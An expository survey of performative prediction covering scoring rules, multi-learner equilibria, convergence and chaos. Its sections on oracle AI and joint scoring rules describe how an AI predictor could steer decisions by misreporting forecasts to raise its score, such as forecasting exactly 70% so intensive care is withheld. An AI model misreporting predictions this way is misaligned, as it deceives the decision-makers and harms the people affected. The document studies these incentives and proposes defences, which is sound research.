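Another example from Miller and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that the lowest error is always desirable. Outcomes equal the model's forecast on average, and their spread is proportional to the forecast. Every model is stable because every forecast is right on average. The optimal model forecasts zero for everyone, because the outcome is then always zero and the forecast has no error. If the outcome were an exam mark, the most accurate model would forecast zero for every pupil and cause them all to fail.

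Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, worked out how far this incentive goes for yes-or-no outcomes. As with the coin, the average squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the true frequency, plus the outcome's uncertainty. Since that uncertainty shrinks as the frequency approaches 0% or 100%, a forecast that pushes the frequency towards either extreme can have a lower average error even if it leaves a larger gap.

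One of their cases is a drug with a placebo effect. Suppose it would cure 60% of patients without any forecast, and the actual cure rate is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.3 on the published forecast and 0.7 on this underlying rate. A forecast of 60% is then accurate, with an average squared error of 0.24. The forecast with the lowest error is 67.5%, which raises the actual cure rate to about 62% and lowers the error to 0.238. A company that publishes this forecast overstates its drug's cure rate by about five percentage points to reduce its error by less than 1%. If the weight on the forecast rises to 0.5, the forecast with the lowest error is 100%, and 80% of patients recover. More patients get better, but the forecast misleads anyone comparing this drug with a rival.

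The problem is smaller when forecasts are self-defeating. Suppose road A would be the quieter of two roads 60% of the time, and drivers react against the forecast with the same strength of 0.3. If a provider ignores the reaction and forecasts 60%, A is quieter only 54% of the time. The lowest-error forecast is about 54.4%, and A is then quieter 55.7% of the time, so accounting for the reaction makes the forecast more accurate and disturbs the traffic less. But if the provider updates faster than drivers react and the feedback is strong, minimising the long-run error makes traffic swing between the two roads, because heavily lopsided traffic is easier to predict.

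These formulas assume a linear response and a single yes-or-no outcome. The incentive to steer outcomes doesn't depend on these assumptions, because squared error also splits into a gap and a remaining uncertainty for many other kinds of outcome.

If the outcomes themselves matter, a learner can include them in its loss. Miller and colleagues suggest that a bank could penalise average default rates above some target, and they show that a convex penalty on the data keeps the performative risk convex for the shift-and-stretch maps they study. Such a penalty has no effect on retraining. The penalty depends only on the data, so it adds nothing to the fixed-data term, and the stable models are the same with or without it.

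### Paying forecasters to be honest

Another possible solution is to change how forecasters are rewarded. A strictly proper scoring rule pays forecasters based on their forecast and the outcome, so that only reporting their true beliefs maximises their expected payment. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They had in mind "oracle AI", a proposal to make advanced AI safer by having it only answer questions about the future. In their model, a forecaster who reports p believes f(p) once the report is public, so an honest report is a fixed point, with p = f(p).

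Suppose the function f, which determines how a report affects the outcome probabilities, is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. The report with the highest expected payment is then provably almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Moving slightly away from an honest report incurs a penalty that grows with the square of the misreport, but it also shifts the outcome probabilities, which changes the expected payment in direct proportion to the misreport. For a small enough misreport in the right direction, the gain is therefore larger than the penalty.

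With the quadratic score (squared error turned into a payment) and two outcomes, a forecaster can be up to 10 percentage points off if each unit change in its report moves the true probability by 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with randomly drawn linear responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the highest-scoring report and the forecaster's beliefs averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs.

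For two outcomes, a suitable rule can make the inaccuracy as small as one likes. The inaccuracy depends on the ratio of the slope of the payment for honest reports to its curvature, and an exponential function can keep that ratio small everywhere. But the penalty for an error then varies greatly with the probability. If the true probability moves by half of any change in the report and the permitted inaccuracy is 0.01, a small error near a probability of ⅔ is penalized about 360 times as much as the same error near ½. Any rule that achieves the same accuracy has penalties that grow exponentially in this way. For three or more outcomes, no rule can make the inaccuracy arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is small, the unavoidable inaccuracy is at least proportional to that influence.

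Honesty also doesn't determine which outcome the forecaster brings about. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. The quadratic scoring rule gives 10% and 90% the same expected score, and 60% a lower one. A forecaster choosing among these honest forecasts by score would avoid 60% and be indifferent between 10%, which leaves the bank fairly safe, and 90%, which makes a run very likely.

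Oesterheld and colleagues suggest retraining as a safer way to train forecasters because it reaches a stable forecast without comparing the outcomes that different forecasts would cause. Under a strictly proper score, a stable forecast is by definition honest. Which stable forecast retraining reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that prediction markets in which each trader is small end up close to honest forecasts.

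Perdomo proves that when forecasts affect only outcomes, a learner can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if outcomes respond discontinuously to them. (Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time, and so on.) But Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose an event happens half the time if the forecast is 50%, always if the forecast is higher, and never if it is lower. A forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but has a squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 100% is also calibrated and has no error.

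### How an AI predictor could come to steer decisions

Standard training on past data uses only the fixed-data term, so it isn't obvious why an AI predictor would steer anything. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways it could happen:

- The model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the highest expected score, either because its developers built it that way or because it learned to.
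- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as market competition or a training method that keeps the best-scoring of many models. Models that happen to steer then survive more often.
- The model learns from historical data that it couldn't affect, and its behaviour generalises badly to a setting where it can.
- Developers create powerful models by some process that isn't based on gradients.

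These mechanisms are hypothetical. Hudson illustrates the harm with an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient dies 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% of the time with it. Retraining never settles on a forecast, because a forecast above 70% triggers care that lowers the death rate to 20%, while a lower forecast withholds care and the death rate returns to 90%. The forecast with the lowest error is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to deny the care, so 90% of these patients die. Its squared error averages 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast that triggers the care.

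The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, and choose the better option. The predictor can still steer that choice by giving a false forecast for one of the options. A 90% death rate without the extra care is easier to predict than a 20% death rate with it, so the predictor can score better by claiming that more than 90% of treated patients would die. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single predictor if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

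Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average score of the others. An easier-to-predict action raises everyone's score equally, so no predictor gains from steering towards it. A predictor gains only by being more accurate than its rivals about the action taken. The hospital also has to judge each option by the most favourable forecast for it. Then, if both predictors falsely claim that treatment is useless, either can instead report the true 20%, which gets the treatment chosen and earns that predictor the higher score. In equilibrium the decision-maker picks the best action, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules of this form achieve this, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

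Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in an invented decision problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately included the effect of predictions on the decision. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose but worse at predicting the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With it, accuracy rose across all actions and the decisions kept getting better. Zero-sum scoring also stopped networks from steering after they had already learned to do it. One version, which compared two slightly different predictions from the same network, stopped the steering faster than just removing the incentive to steer.

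The proofs assume that all the predictors know the same true probabilities, which real predictors won't. Predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about rejected actions unless the decision-maker sometimes picks at random among several acceptable actions. The scheme also covers only influence that passes through the decision-maker's choice. It would do nothing about a published election forecast that changes how people vote, unless someone could list the voters' reactions as options and choose between them.

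### Accurate forecasts of a collective failure

In the examples so far, each forecast affects the person or event it is about. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose outcomes also depend on what others do, as in a pandemic. Each player starts with an endowment B and can cooperate at a cost of cB. If the share of cooperators in a player's group is below a threshold, disaster strikes with probability r and takes the endowment. When c is less than r, a player gains from cooperating only if the group is exactly one cooperator short of the threshold. A predictor publishes a forecast of every player's action, and the players respond to what it implies about the others.

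Suppose a group of 20 players needs 10 cooperators, and all 20 trust the forecast. If the forecast names exactly 10 cooperators, each of those 10 sees that the group would fail without them and cooperates. The other 10 see that they aren't needed and don't cooperate. The forecast comes true and the group is safe. If it names 12, everyone concludes that they aren't needed, and nobody cooperates. The retrained predictor then forecasts zero cooperators, which also comes true. If the forecast names 9, the 11 players it left out cooperate, and after the predictor is retrained, nobody does.

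So only one of the 21 possible starting totals leads to success. Góis and colleagues prove that in a fully connected group with randomly drawn starting forecasts, retraining settles within two steps. They also prove that the chance of ending with no cooperators is at least 1 − O(1/N) for N players, so it approaches certainty as the group grows. With B = 1, c = 0.2 and r = 0.4, the 20 players can expect a total payoff of 12 if all defect, compared with 18 if 10 cooperate. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so they score the same on any measure of accuracy.

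The theorem assumes that players believe the forecast completely and cooperate only when they are pivotal. The simulations relaxed the first assumption by having each player compare the forecasts with its own expectations of its neighbours and trust whichever had explained their behaviour better. On networks of 20 players over 20 rounds, predictors trained for accuracy still produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was as low as 0.2 or 0.3. Predictors trained for welfare brought more groups above the threshold, but their forecasts were less accurate.

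Players stop listening to a predictor that is often wrong, which limits how far it can steer them with inaccurate forecasts. In a chain of three players, the best long-run strategy for welfare was to make inaccurate forecasts that brought about full cooperation until trust ran low, and then to correctly forecast that everyone would defect. That forecast caused a round of failure but restored trust.

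Training for welfare also required far more knowledge than retraining does. Welfare depends only on what the players do, so the fixed-data term of the gradient is zero and only the response term is informative. Góis and colleagues gave their predictors the players' exact decision rule, including how trust changes with accuracy. When the gradient left out the changes in trust, cooperation peaked at about 0.4 during training and then fell to about 0.1.

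## When several learners share one population

A bank's applicants can usually go to another bank. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (2025) describes a lending game in which two banks each choose an approval threshold and an interest rate, and customers choose between the banks. The records each bank collects therefore depend on both banks' rules. If one bank cuts its rates, the other bank's next training set changes even if its own model stays the same.

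*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to any number of learners that affect each other in this way. Its examples include navigation apps that forecast travel times on the same roads, universities whose applicants tailor their applications to several schools at once, and ride-hailing firms whose passengers compare prices.

### Stable and Nash equilibria

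Suppose there are n learners, and learner i deploys a model with parameters θᵢ. Let θ, without a subscript, stand for the whole list of models. Each learner has its own distribution map Dᵢ(θ), which takes the whole list as its input. The sensitivity εᵢ now limits how far learner i's data can move when any of the models change:

W(Dᵢ(θ), Dᵢ(θ′)) ≤ εᵢ‖θ − θ′‖

In most applications, rivals affect a learner only through its data, so each learner can retrain as it would alone, without separate information about the others.

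A *performatively stable equilibrium* is a set of models, one per learner, that none would change given the data they jointly produce. If θ* is such a set, then for every learner

θᵢ* = the θᵢ that minimises Riskᵢ(θᵢ, Dᵢ(θ*))

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no learner gains by deviating, counting the deviation's effect on the data. With θ*₋ᵢ for the other learners' models,

θᵢ* = the θᵢ that minimises Riskᵢ(θᵢ, Dᵢ(θᵢ, θ*₋ᵢ))

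The gradient of each learner's performative risk is again the sum of a fixed-data term and a response term. Leaving aside models on the edge of the allowed set, every learner's fixed-data term is zero at a stable equilibrium, while every learner's two terms cancel at a Nash equilibrium. With one learner, a stable equilibrium is the stable model and a Nash equilibrium is the optimal model.

A single learner never does worse at the optimal model than at the stable one, but several learners can all do worse at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable equilibrium. An invented example, based on the pricing model of Narang and colleagues, shows this. Two ride-hailing firms charge p₁ and p₂. Firm 1's demand is 12 − p₁ + p₂ and firm 2's is 12 − p₂ + p₁, so every customer one firm loses by raising its price goes to the other. Each firm wants to maximise its revenue minus a penalty of 1.5 times the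 square of its price.

A firm that retrains takes its current demand as given and sets its price at a third of that demand. Both firms end up charging 4, and each scores 48 − 24 = 24. If one firm knew how its price affects its own demand, it would cut its price to 3.2 while its rival still charged 4, and score 25.6. But if both firms did this, they would end up at the Nash price of 3 and score only 22.5 each, because the response term makes each firm count the customers it wins but not the ones its rival loses. The firms therefore do better by ignoring the feedback, although their passengers pay more. Narang and colleagues leave open how the two equilibria compare in general with the best joint outcome.

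### The joint contraction condition

Assume that every learner's loss is strongly convex with the same γ, and let βᵢ be the smoothness of learner i's loss. The joint contraction factor is

ρ = √[(ε₁β₁/γ)² + … + (εₙβₙ/γ)²]

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable equilibrium θ*. When all the learners retrain in every round, they converge to it from any starting point:

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ ρ‖θₜ − θ*‖

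The proof by Narang and colleagues follows the single-learner argument. If two lists of deployed models are a distance r apart, the slope of learner i's loss at any given model differs by at most εᵢβᵢr between the two cases. By Pythagoras, the vector formed by stacking all the learners' slopes differs by at most r√[(ε₁β₁)² + … + (εₙβₙ)²], which equals γρr. Strong convexity again keeps the retrained lists within ρr of each other.

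If rivals affect a learner's loss only through the data, each learner's own γᵢ can replace the common γ. This helps when a learner's loss has little curvature (a small γᵢ) and its feedback is weak. Suppose one learner has εβ = 0.9 and γ = 1.5, and another has εβ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5. The ratio εβ/γ is 0.6 for both, so ρ is 0.85 and the learners converge. A common γ would have to be 0.5, the smaller value, which gives ρ = 1.9 and no guarantee of convergence.

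For n learners with equal ratios εᵢβᵢ/γ, the theorem requires each ratio to be below 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred learners. The condition can become harder to meet faster than 1/√n shrinks, because εᵢ may also rise as more learners influence the same data.

Learners can also take one gradient step per data point instead of retraining fully. The condition is still ρ < 1, but the proof requires about 1/(1 − ρ)² times as many data points as the same problem would need without feedback. That is about 1.6 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.8.

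The factor 1 − ρ also appears in a bound on how far apart the two kinds of equilibrium can be. If a one-unit change in the data changes learner i's loss by at most Lᵢ, Narang and colleagues show that the distance is at most

√[(L₁ε₁)² + … + (Lₙεₙ)²] / (γ(1 − ρ))

For one learner this is Lε/(γ(1 − ρ)), which improves on Perdomo and colleagues' bound of 2Lε/γ only when ρ is below ½.

### One learner converges, six diverge

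In another invented example, each of n learners predicts the same outcome, which equals 10 plus 0.2 times the sum of their predictions. The loss is the squared error, so each learner's best new prediction is the last outcome. After one round they all make the same prediction θ, and each later round replaces θ with 10 + 0.2nθ. The contraction factor is therefore 0.2n, which grows with the number of learners.

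| Learners | Contraction factor | Stable prediction | Rounds to remove 99% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 16.7 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 25 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 50 | 21 |
| 5 | 1.0 | none | – |
| 6 | 1.2 | −50 | never |

When four learners start from zero and retrain repeatedly, each predicts 10, then 18, 24.4 and 29.5, approaching 50. With five learners, each prediction rises by 10 every round, and no stable equilibrium exists. With six, there is a stable equilibrium at −50, but retraining from zero gives 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and ever larger numbers.

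The theorem gives the same limit. If every learner raises its prediction by 1, the outcome rises by 0.2n and the list of predictions moves a distance of √n. No other change of that length moves the outcome more, so each learner's sensitivity is 0.2n/√n, or 0.2√n. When β equals γ, the joint factor is √(n × 0.04n) = 0.2n.

Testing each learner alone would not reveal the problem. If five of the six learners keep their models fixed, the sixth settles within a few rounds because its contraction factor is only 0.2. All six would pass this test but diverge when they update together. Adding a fifth learner identical to the first four is enough to remove the equilibrium, even though the individual learners have not changed.

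Retraining one at a time doesn't help either. If all six predict 50 and one of them retrains until it settles, it reaches 75, and the next one to do so reaches 81.25. If all six move only halfway to the refitted model in each round, their distance from the equilibrium still grows, by 10% a round instead of 20%.

### Who affects whom

In that example every learner affects every other equally. When influence is uneven, the condition of Narang and colleagues can be much too strict, because εᵢ combines all the influences on learner i into one number. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) lists each influence separately in a matrix Γ. The entry Γᵢⱼ is the largest change in the slope of learner i's loss per unit of change in learner j's model, divided by γᵢ. It limits how far a change in j's model can move i's next model.

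If two runs of retraining start from different models, multiplying the list of gaps between them by Γ gives an upper bound on the gaps one round later. Repeated multiplication by Γ shrinks every list to zero exactly when the spectral radius of Γ, its long-run growth factor per multiplication, is below 1. In that case the gaps also shrink to zero, and Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium.

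Suppose nine learners stand in a ring and each affects only the next one, with strength 0.5. A disturbance halves at every step around the ring, so it dies out. The spectral radius is 0.5, but the factor ρ of Narang and colleagues is 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. For linear models of this kind with squared error, Mahrous and Di Pietro show that their test is never stricter than that of Narang and colleagues. In the n-learner example, every entry of Γ is 0.2 and the spectral radius is 0.2n, so the tests agree.

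A spectral radius below 1 doesn't rule out large errors before the learners converge. Suppose that raising one learner's forecast by 1 shifts a second learner's data by 10, and that the forecasts have no other effect on the data. The spectral radius is 0, and both learners settle within two rounds. But an initial error of 1 in the first learner's forecast causes an error of 10 in the second's after one round.

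For a spectral radius of 1 + δ, above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct problems on which no learning rule does well for about the first 1/δ rounds. The learners are in one of two hidden situations, whose equilibria lie far apart on opposite sides of zero, and the data are too noisy to tell which one during those rounds. Over that period, the expected excess loss accumulates in proportion to the number of rounds. Sharing all the observations would not help, because even a learner that saw them all could not tell the two situations apart.

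This rules out a general guarantee when the spectral radius is above 1, but learners can still settle in some of these cases. The six learners face no noise, so if they knew the formula for the outcome, they could all move straight to −50 and stay there. Retraining may also still converge, because the entries of Γ are worst-case limits. Those entries are hard to measure, because each describes how one learner's problem would change if another learner deployed a different model, and an outside shock that affects both learners can look like influence between them.

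### What finding a Nash equilibrium requires

Learners that account for their effect on the data need stronger conditions to settle. Let H(θ) be the list of gradients of the learners' performative risks, each taken with respect to that learner's own model. The game is *strongly monotone* if, for some positive number m and any two lists of models,

(H(θ) − H(θ′)) · (θ − θ′) ≥ m‖θ − θ′‖²

With one learner, strong monotonicity means that the performative risk is strongly convex. With several, it ensures that when all of them take small gradient descent steps at the same time, their steps don't undo each other. A strongly monotone game on a closed and bounded set of models has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

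Narang and colleagues prove that the game is strongly monotone, with m = (1 − 2ρ)γ, if ρ is below ½ and the response terms, with the losses held fixed, satisfy the same inequality with m = 0. They apply this to rival platforms that forecast an election margin. If each platform's model is a single number and all rivals are alike, the condition on the response terms requires a platform's own effect on its data to be at least as large as its rivals' combined effect.

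They call these conditions strong. In the n-learner example, the conditions hold for at most two learners, although the game is strongly monotone for up to four. With six learners, accounting for the feedback makes the predictions diverge faster than ordinary retraining does. A learner that correctly allows for its own effect but takes the others' predictions as given chooses 12.5 + 1.25θ when the others predict θ. The distance from equilibrium then grows by a quarter each round, compared with a fifth under ordinary retraining.

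The learners also need the response term, and how hard it is to find depends on the information available to them. Let d be the total number of parameters across all learners, and let Δ be the target for the average squared distance from the Nash equilibrium.

- A learner that observes only its own losses needs a derivative-free method, which takes on the order of d²/Δ² rounds.
- If the data shift in proportion to everyone's parameters and each learner knows its own effect, about d/Δ rounds are enough. A learner doesn't need to know its rivals' effects, because the data it collects already reflect them.
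- If the shift is proportional but its size is unknown, learners can estimate it while they train. The rate is again about d/Δ, apart from terms that depend on noise.

*Solving Decision-Dependent Games by Learning from Feedback* (2023) also has the players learn from feedback how their decisions change the data distribution, to find a Nash equilibrium. If the population's true response doesn't have the form the players assume, such methods may converge to the wrong models or fail to converge.

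### Shared, linked and separate populations

Kehrenberg and colleagues sort problems with several learners by whose models affect whose data. If the learners are banks, those in a shared population compete for the same customers and see the same distribution. In linked local populations, each bank has its own customers, who also respond to what other banks offer. In separate populations, customers react only to their own bank, and the banks' problems are connected only because they want to use a common model.

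Piliouras and Yu (2022) study the shared case in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*. They prove that learners who update too aggressively can behave chaotically. Under certain conditions, however, the stable equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium and the models with the lowest total error are the same. The n-learner example has this property. When four learners all predict 50, the outcome is 50, so each has zero error and none can improve.

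Narang and colleagues' theorem covers linked populations, including the shared case, in which all the maps Dᵢ are the same. *Network Effects in Performative Prediction Games* (2023) places the learners on a network where only neighbours affect each other's data. Mahrous and Di Pietro's matrix suits such networks well because its entries are zero for learners who don't affect each other.

Li, Yau and Wai (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*, analyse separate populations. One of their examples is a spam filter that several regional mail servers train together, although each server's users react only to the version deployed in their own region. The learners look for a common model that minimises their average loss on the data it produces across all the regions. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

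(average of the εᵢ) × β/γ < 1

and there are problems on which it diverges when this fails. Only the average sensitivity matters, so some learners can have feedback strong enough to make them diverge on their own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outcome in region i is 1 + εᵢθ, the loss is the squared error, and the sensitivities of four regions are 1.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Retraining on the first region alone would diverge. The best common model is the average outcome, 1 + 0.7θ, so joint retraining converges to 3.33. But the outcome is then 6.33 in the first region and 2.33 in the others, so the common model is wrong in every region. Each learner would change it if it could retrain on its own data alone, so the stability depends on the learners' commitment to a common model.

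Li and colleagues point out that when all sensitivities are equal, Narang and colleagues' condition is stricter by a factor of √n. That comparison makes consensus look more helpful than it is, because learners that did not seek a common model would each converge whenever εᵢβ/γ was below 1, which for equal sensitivities is exactly the consensus condition. Consensus relaxes the requirement only when sensitivities differ, and it can also prevent convergence. If the first region's sensitivity were 4 instead of 1.6, the average would be 1.3 and all four learners would diverge, including three that would have converged alone.

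Learners do not need to share their data. In the algorithm that Li and colleagues study, each learner averages its model with those of its neighbours on a communication network, takes a gradient step on one local data point, and deploys the result. After t rounds, the expected squared distance to the common stable model falls in proportion to 1/t, and the squared disagreement between learners falls in proportion to 1/t². Sparse networks and very different populations slow convergence in the early rounds but do not reduce its long-run rate.

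### Retraining without knowing the distribution maps

To check any of these conditions, learners would have to know sensitivities that they can't observe directly. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, replace the product εᵢβᵢ with one number, ε̂ᵢ, that learners can estimate as they go. After each round, learner i calculates the gradient of its loss at its current model twice, once on the new data and once on the previous data. It divides the difference by the distance that the whole list of models has moved, and keeps the largest ratio seen so far. Retraining converges if

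γ > √(ε̂₁² + … + ε̂ₙ²)

provided that the ε̂ᵢ really do bound the response over the region that retraining explores. With finite samples the proof requires γ to be more than twice the square root, so the method adds a penalty on large parameters that raises γ to 2.1 times it.

With this method, learners don't need to bound βᵢ or estimate earth mover's distances. The maps can have any form as long as the gradients respond to them at a limited rate, so sudden jumps are still a problem. The learners' game must also be strongly monotone with the data held fixed and the penalty added. As with a single learner, comparing successive rounds gives only a lower limit on the true sensitivity, so the estimate can be too low. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that models with many parameters need large samples.

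The penalty also moves the equilibrium. Suppose the method is applied to the six diverging learners, with half the squared error as the loss so that γ = 1. It would measure a joint sensitivity of 1.2 and raise γ to 2.52. Retraining would then converge quickly, but every learner would predict about 7.6, far below the outcome of about 19.1. Zhong and colleagues prove that among penalties of equal convexity, theirs gives the smallest upper bound on how far the equilibrium moves, but the bound can still be large.

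In their simulation of two rival forecasting platforms, the method settled within five rounds. The platforms' combined error was 0.027, compared with at least 0.10 for ordinary retraining. The error was the same at all four strengths of feedback tested, probably because the simulated outcomes stay close to zero when the models do. A penalty that pulls the models towards zero then weakens the feedback with little loss of accuracy. In the six-learner example, the outcome would be 10 even if everyone predicted zero, so the same penalty reduces accuracy much more.

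## How adding learners can produce cycles and chaos

The six learners in the earlier example diverged even when they took smaller steps, because the outcome rose with their predictions. When the outcome instead falls as the predictions rise, learners overshoot, correct and overshoot again, but the swings die out if the steps are small enough. Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed step size, the learners in one such system behave chaotically once their combined influence is large enough.

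### A population that moves against its forecasters

In their model, n learners predict the same outcome y from a list of features x. Learner i's model θᵢ is a list of weights, one per feature, which can't be negative and must sum to 1. The prediction is the weighted sum θᵢ · x, and the outcome is

y = (θ₀ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₙθₙ) · x + noise

Here θ₀ is a fixed baseline and λᵢ > 0 is learner i's influence. In the paper's example, the learners are hedge funds forecasting a price, and λᵢ stands for fund i's capital. The total influence L is the sum of the λᵢ, and the loss is squared error.

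If no feature is a combination of the others, this model has exactly one stable equilibrium, which also has the lowest total error. All learners have the same model there because they all fit the same outcomes. If learner i then raises its prediction slightly, its own error changes by 1 + λᵢ times that amount and every other learner's error changes by λᵢ times that amount, all in the same direction. A change that doesn't improve a learner's predictions on fixed data therefore doesn't improve them after the data respond. The learners have no reason to steer outcomes, so any cycles or chaos come from how they learn.

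The learners use exponentiated gradient. In each round, a learner multiplies each weight by exp(−η × the slope of its loss with respect to that weight), where η is the step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learner computes the slope from the current data, so it ignores its own effect on the data, as in ordinary retraining.

Piliouras and Yu prove that if the influences are fixed and the steps are small enough, the learners converge to the stable equilibrium from any start in which every weight is positive. This holds for any number of features, under some technical conditions, and the learners' step sizes can differ within a fixed ratio. They also prove that with two features, for any common step size, however small, there is a level L* such that the dynamics are chaotic whenever the total influence L is at least L*.

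### Eight learners settle and nine do not

The paper's numerical case has two independent features with variances of 3 and 7, a baseline of zero and a step size of 0.05. Let p be the weight on the first feature, so the second has weight 1 − p. If all learners start with the same model they stay identical, and one number describes them all. The two slopes of the loss differ by 20(1 + L)(p − 0.7), so each round multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by

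exp(−u(p − v)), with u = 20η(1 + L) and v = 0.7

The stable point is p = v. The odds fall when p is above v and rise when it is below. The number u measures how strongly the learners correct these deviations.

Piliouras and Yu don't calculate where this correction becomes too strong, but it takes only a few lines. If p is above v by a small amount δ, the logarithm of the odds falls by uδ. Near v, a small change in the log-odds changes p by v(1 − v) times as much. The next deviation is therefore

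(1 − u·v(1 − v)) × δ

The swings shrink if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so the stable point becomes unstable when u·v(1 − v) exceeds 2. With v = 0.7, this happens when u exceeds 9.52. A step size of 0.05 makes u equal to 1 + L, so the point stays stable only if L is no more than about 8.52. If each learner has an influence of 1, at most eight learners can settle.

The table shows what happens when p starts at 0.2. The chaos at L = 14 comes from the paper, and the other entries are calculated from the formula above.

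| Learners | u | Multiplier near 0.7 | Long-run weight on the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | −0.05 | settles at 0.7 almost at once |
| 8 | 9 | −0.89 | settles at 0.7 after many swings |
| 9 | 10 | −1.10 | alternates between 0.57 and 0.83 |
| 12 | 13 | −1.73 | repeats 0.41, 0.97, 0.48, 0.94 |
| 14 | 15 | −2.15 | never settles into a visible pattern |

Halving the step size to 0.025 halves u for any given L and raises the limit on L to about 18. The stable point remains stable as long as η(1 + L) is below 0.476, so as the learners' total influence grows, they have to reduce their step size roughly in inverse proportion. Full retraining, the case covered by the joint contraction condition, would multiply the deviation by −L each round, so it would converge only for L below 1. With three or more learners of unit influence, it would end up alternating between putting all the weight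 on one feature and all of it on the other.

With fourteen learners, the first seven weights are 0.2, 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472 and 0.965. A second run that starts from 0.201 instead of 0.2 stays within 0.02 of the first for twelve rounds. By round 19, the weight is 0.30 in the first run and 0.56 in the second. The rule contains no randomness, but forecasting round 19 requires knowing the starting weight much more precisely than to one part in two hundred.

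### Why a three-round cycle implies chaos

Piliouras and Yu use one of several definitions of chaos, which Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke introduced in 1975. Under this definition, a system is chaotic if it has an uncountably infinite set of starting points where the paths from any two keep coming arbitrarily close together and then moving apart by more than some fixed distance. These paths can't all settle down to the same point or cycle.

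Li and Yorke also proved a simple test for chaos in any continuous rule that maps an interval into itself. If four successive values a, b, c and d fall twice and then return at least to where they began (a > b > c and d ≥ a), the rule is chaotic and has cycles of every length. The same is true if the values rise twice and then fall at least back to where they began (a < b < c and d ≤ a). Any cycle of length three passes the test, hence the slogan "period three implies chaos". Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) state the test in full in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*.

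To find such a cycle, Piliouras and Yu name the features so that v is below ½ when L is large. In the numerical case this means following the weight on the second feature, for which v is 0.3. When u is large, the argument goes as follows:

1. Start from a weight x₀ somewhat below v, chosen so that the next weight is x₁ = 1 − 1/u. Nearly all the weight is now on one feature.
2. This is far above v, so the next correction multiplies the odds by roughly exp(−u(1 − v)). The weight x₂ is almost zero.
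3. From there the odds can grow by a factor of at most exp(uv) in one round. Since v is less than 1 − v, this can't undo the previous fall, and x₃ is still close to zero.

So x₃ < x₀ < x₁. By a theorem from 1982, any such sequence implies that a three-round cycle exists, and by the Li–Yorke theorem, a three-round cycle implies chaos. The learners overcorrect so far in one direction that they need more than one round to come back.

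The proof works only for sufficiently large L and doesn't give a threshold. In the numerical case, three-round cycles first appear at L = 17, so the chaos at L = 14 needs a different justification. Looking at every second round is enough. Starting from p = 0.665, the weight is 0.539 after two rounds, 0.297 after four and 0.684 after six. Because it falls twice and then rises above its starting value, the two-round rule is chaotic, and therefore so is the original rule.

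A typical run can look regular even when the system is chaotic in this sense, because the set of chaotic starting points can be so thin that a randomly chosen start almost never lands in it. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) gives a computer-certified three-round cycle in a congestion game, a game in which each option gets worse as more players choose it. The game's equilibrium loses stability at a step size of 3.73, and the three-round cycle exists at every step size from 6.4 to 7.6. The paper also notes that windows of step sizes with regular cycles lie between the chaotic ones, so a practitioner who sees a regular cycle can't conclude that a slightly larger step would be safe.

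### Which assumptions matter

Whether cycles appear depends mostly on the direction of the feedback. In the lending example, outcomes move with the predictions instead of against them. Reversing the sign of the influences in the numerical case makes u smaller, and once their total strength exceeds 1, u is negative. The weight then drifts steadily to 0 or 1 without cycling. In later slides, Piliouras and Yu suggest that more drivers following a navigation app, more banks issuing credit scores, or heavier reliance on predictive policing would push a system towards chaos. Their suggestion fits traffic well, because drivers avoid roads that an app reports as busy, but it fits credit only if borrowers' outcomes move against the scores.

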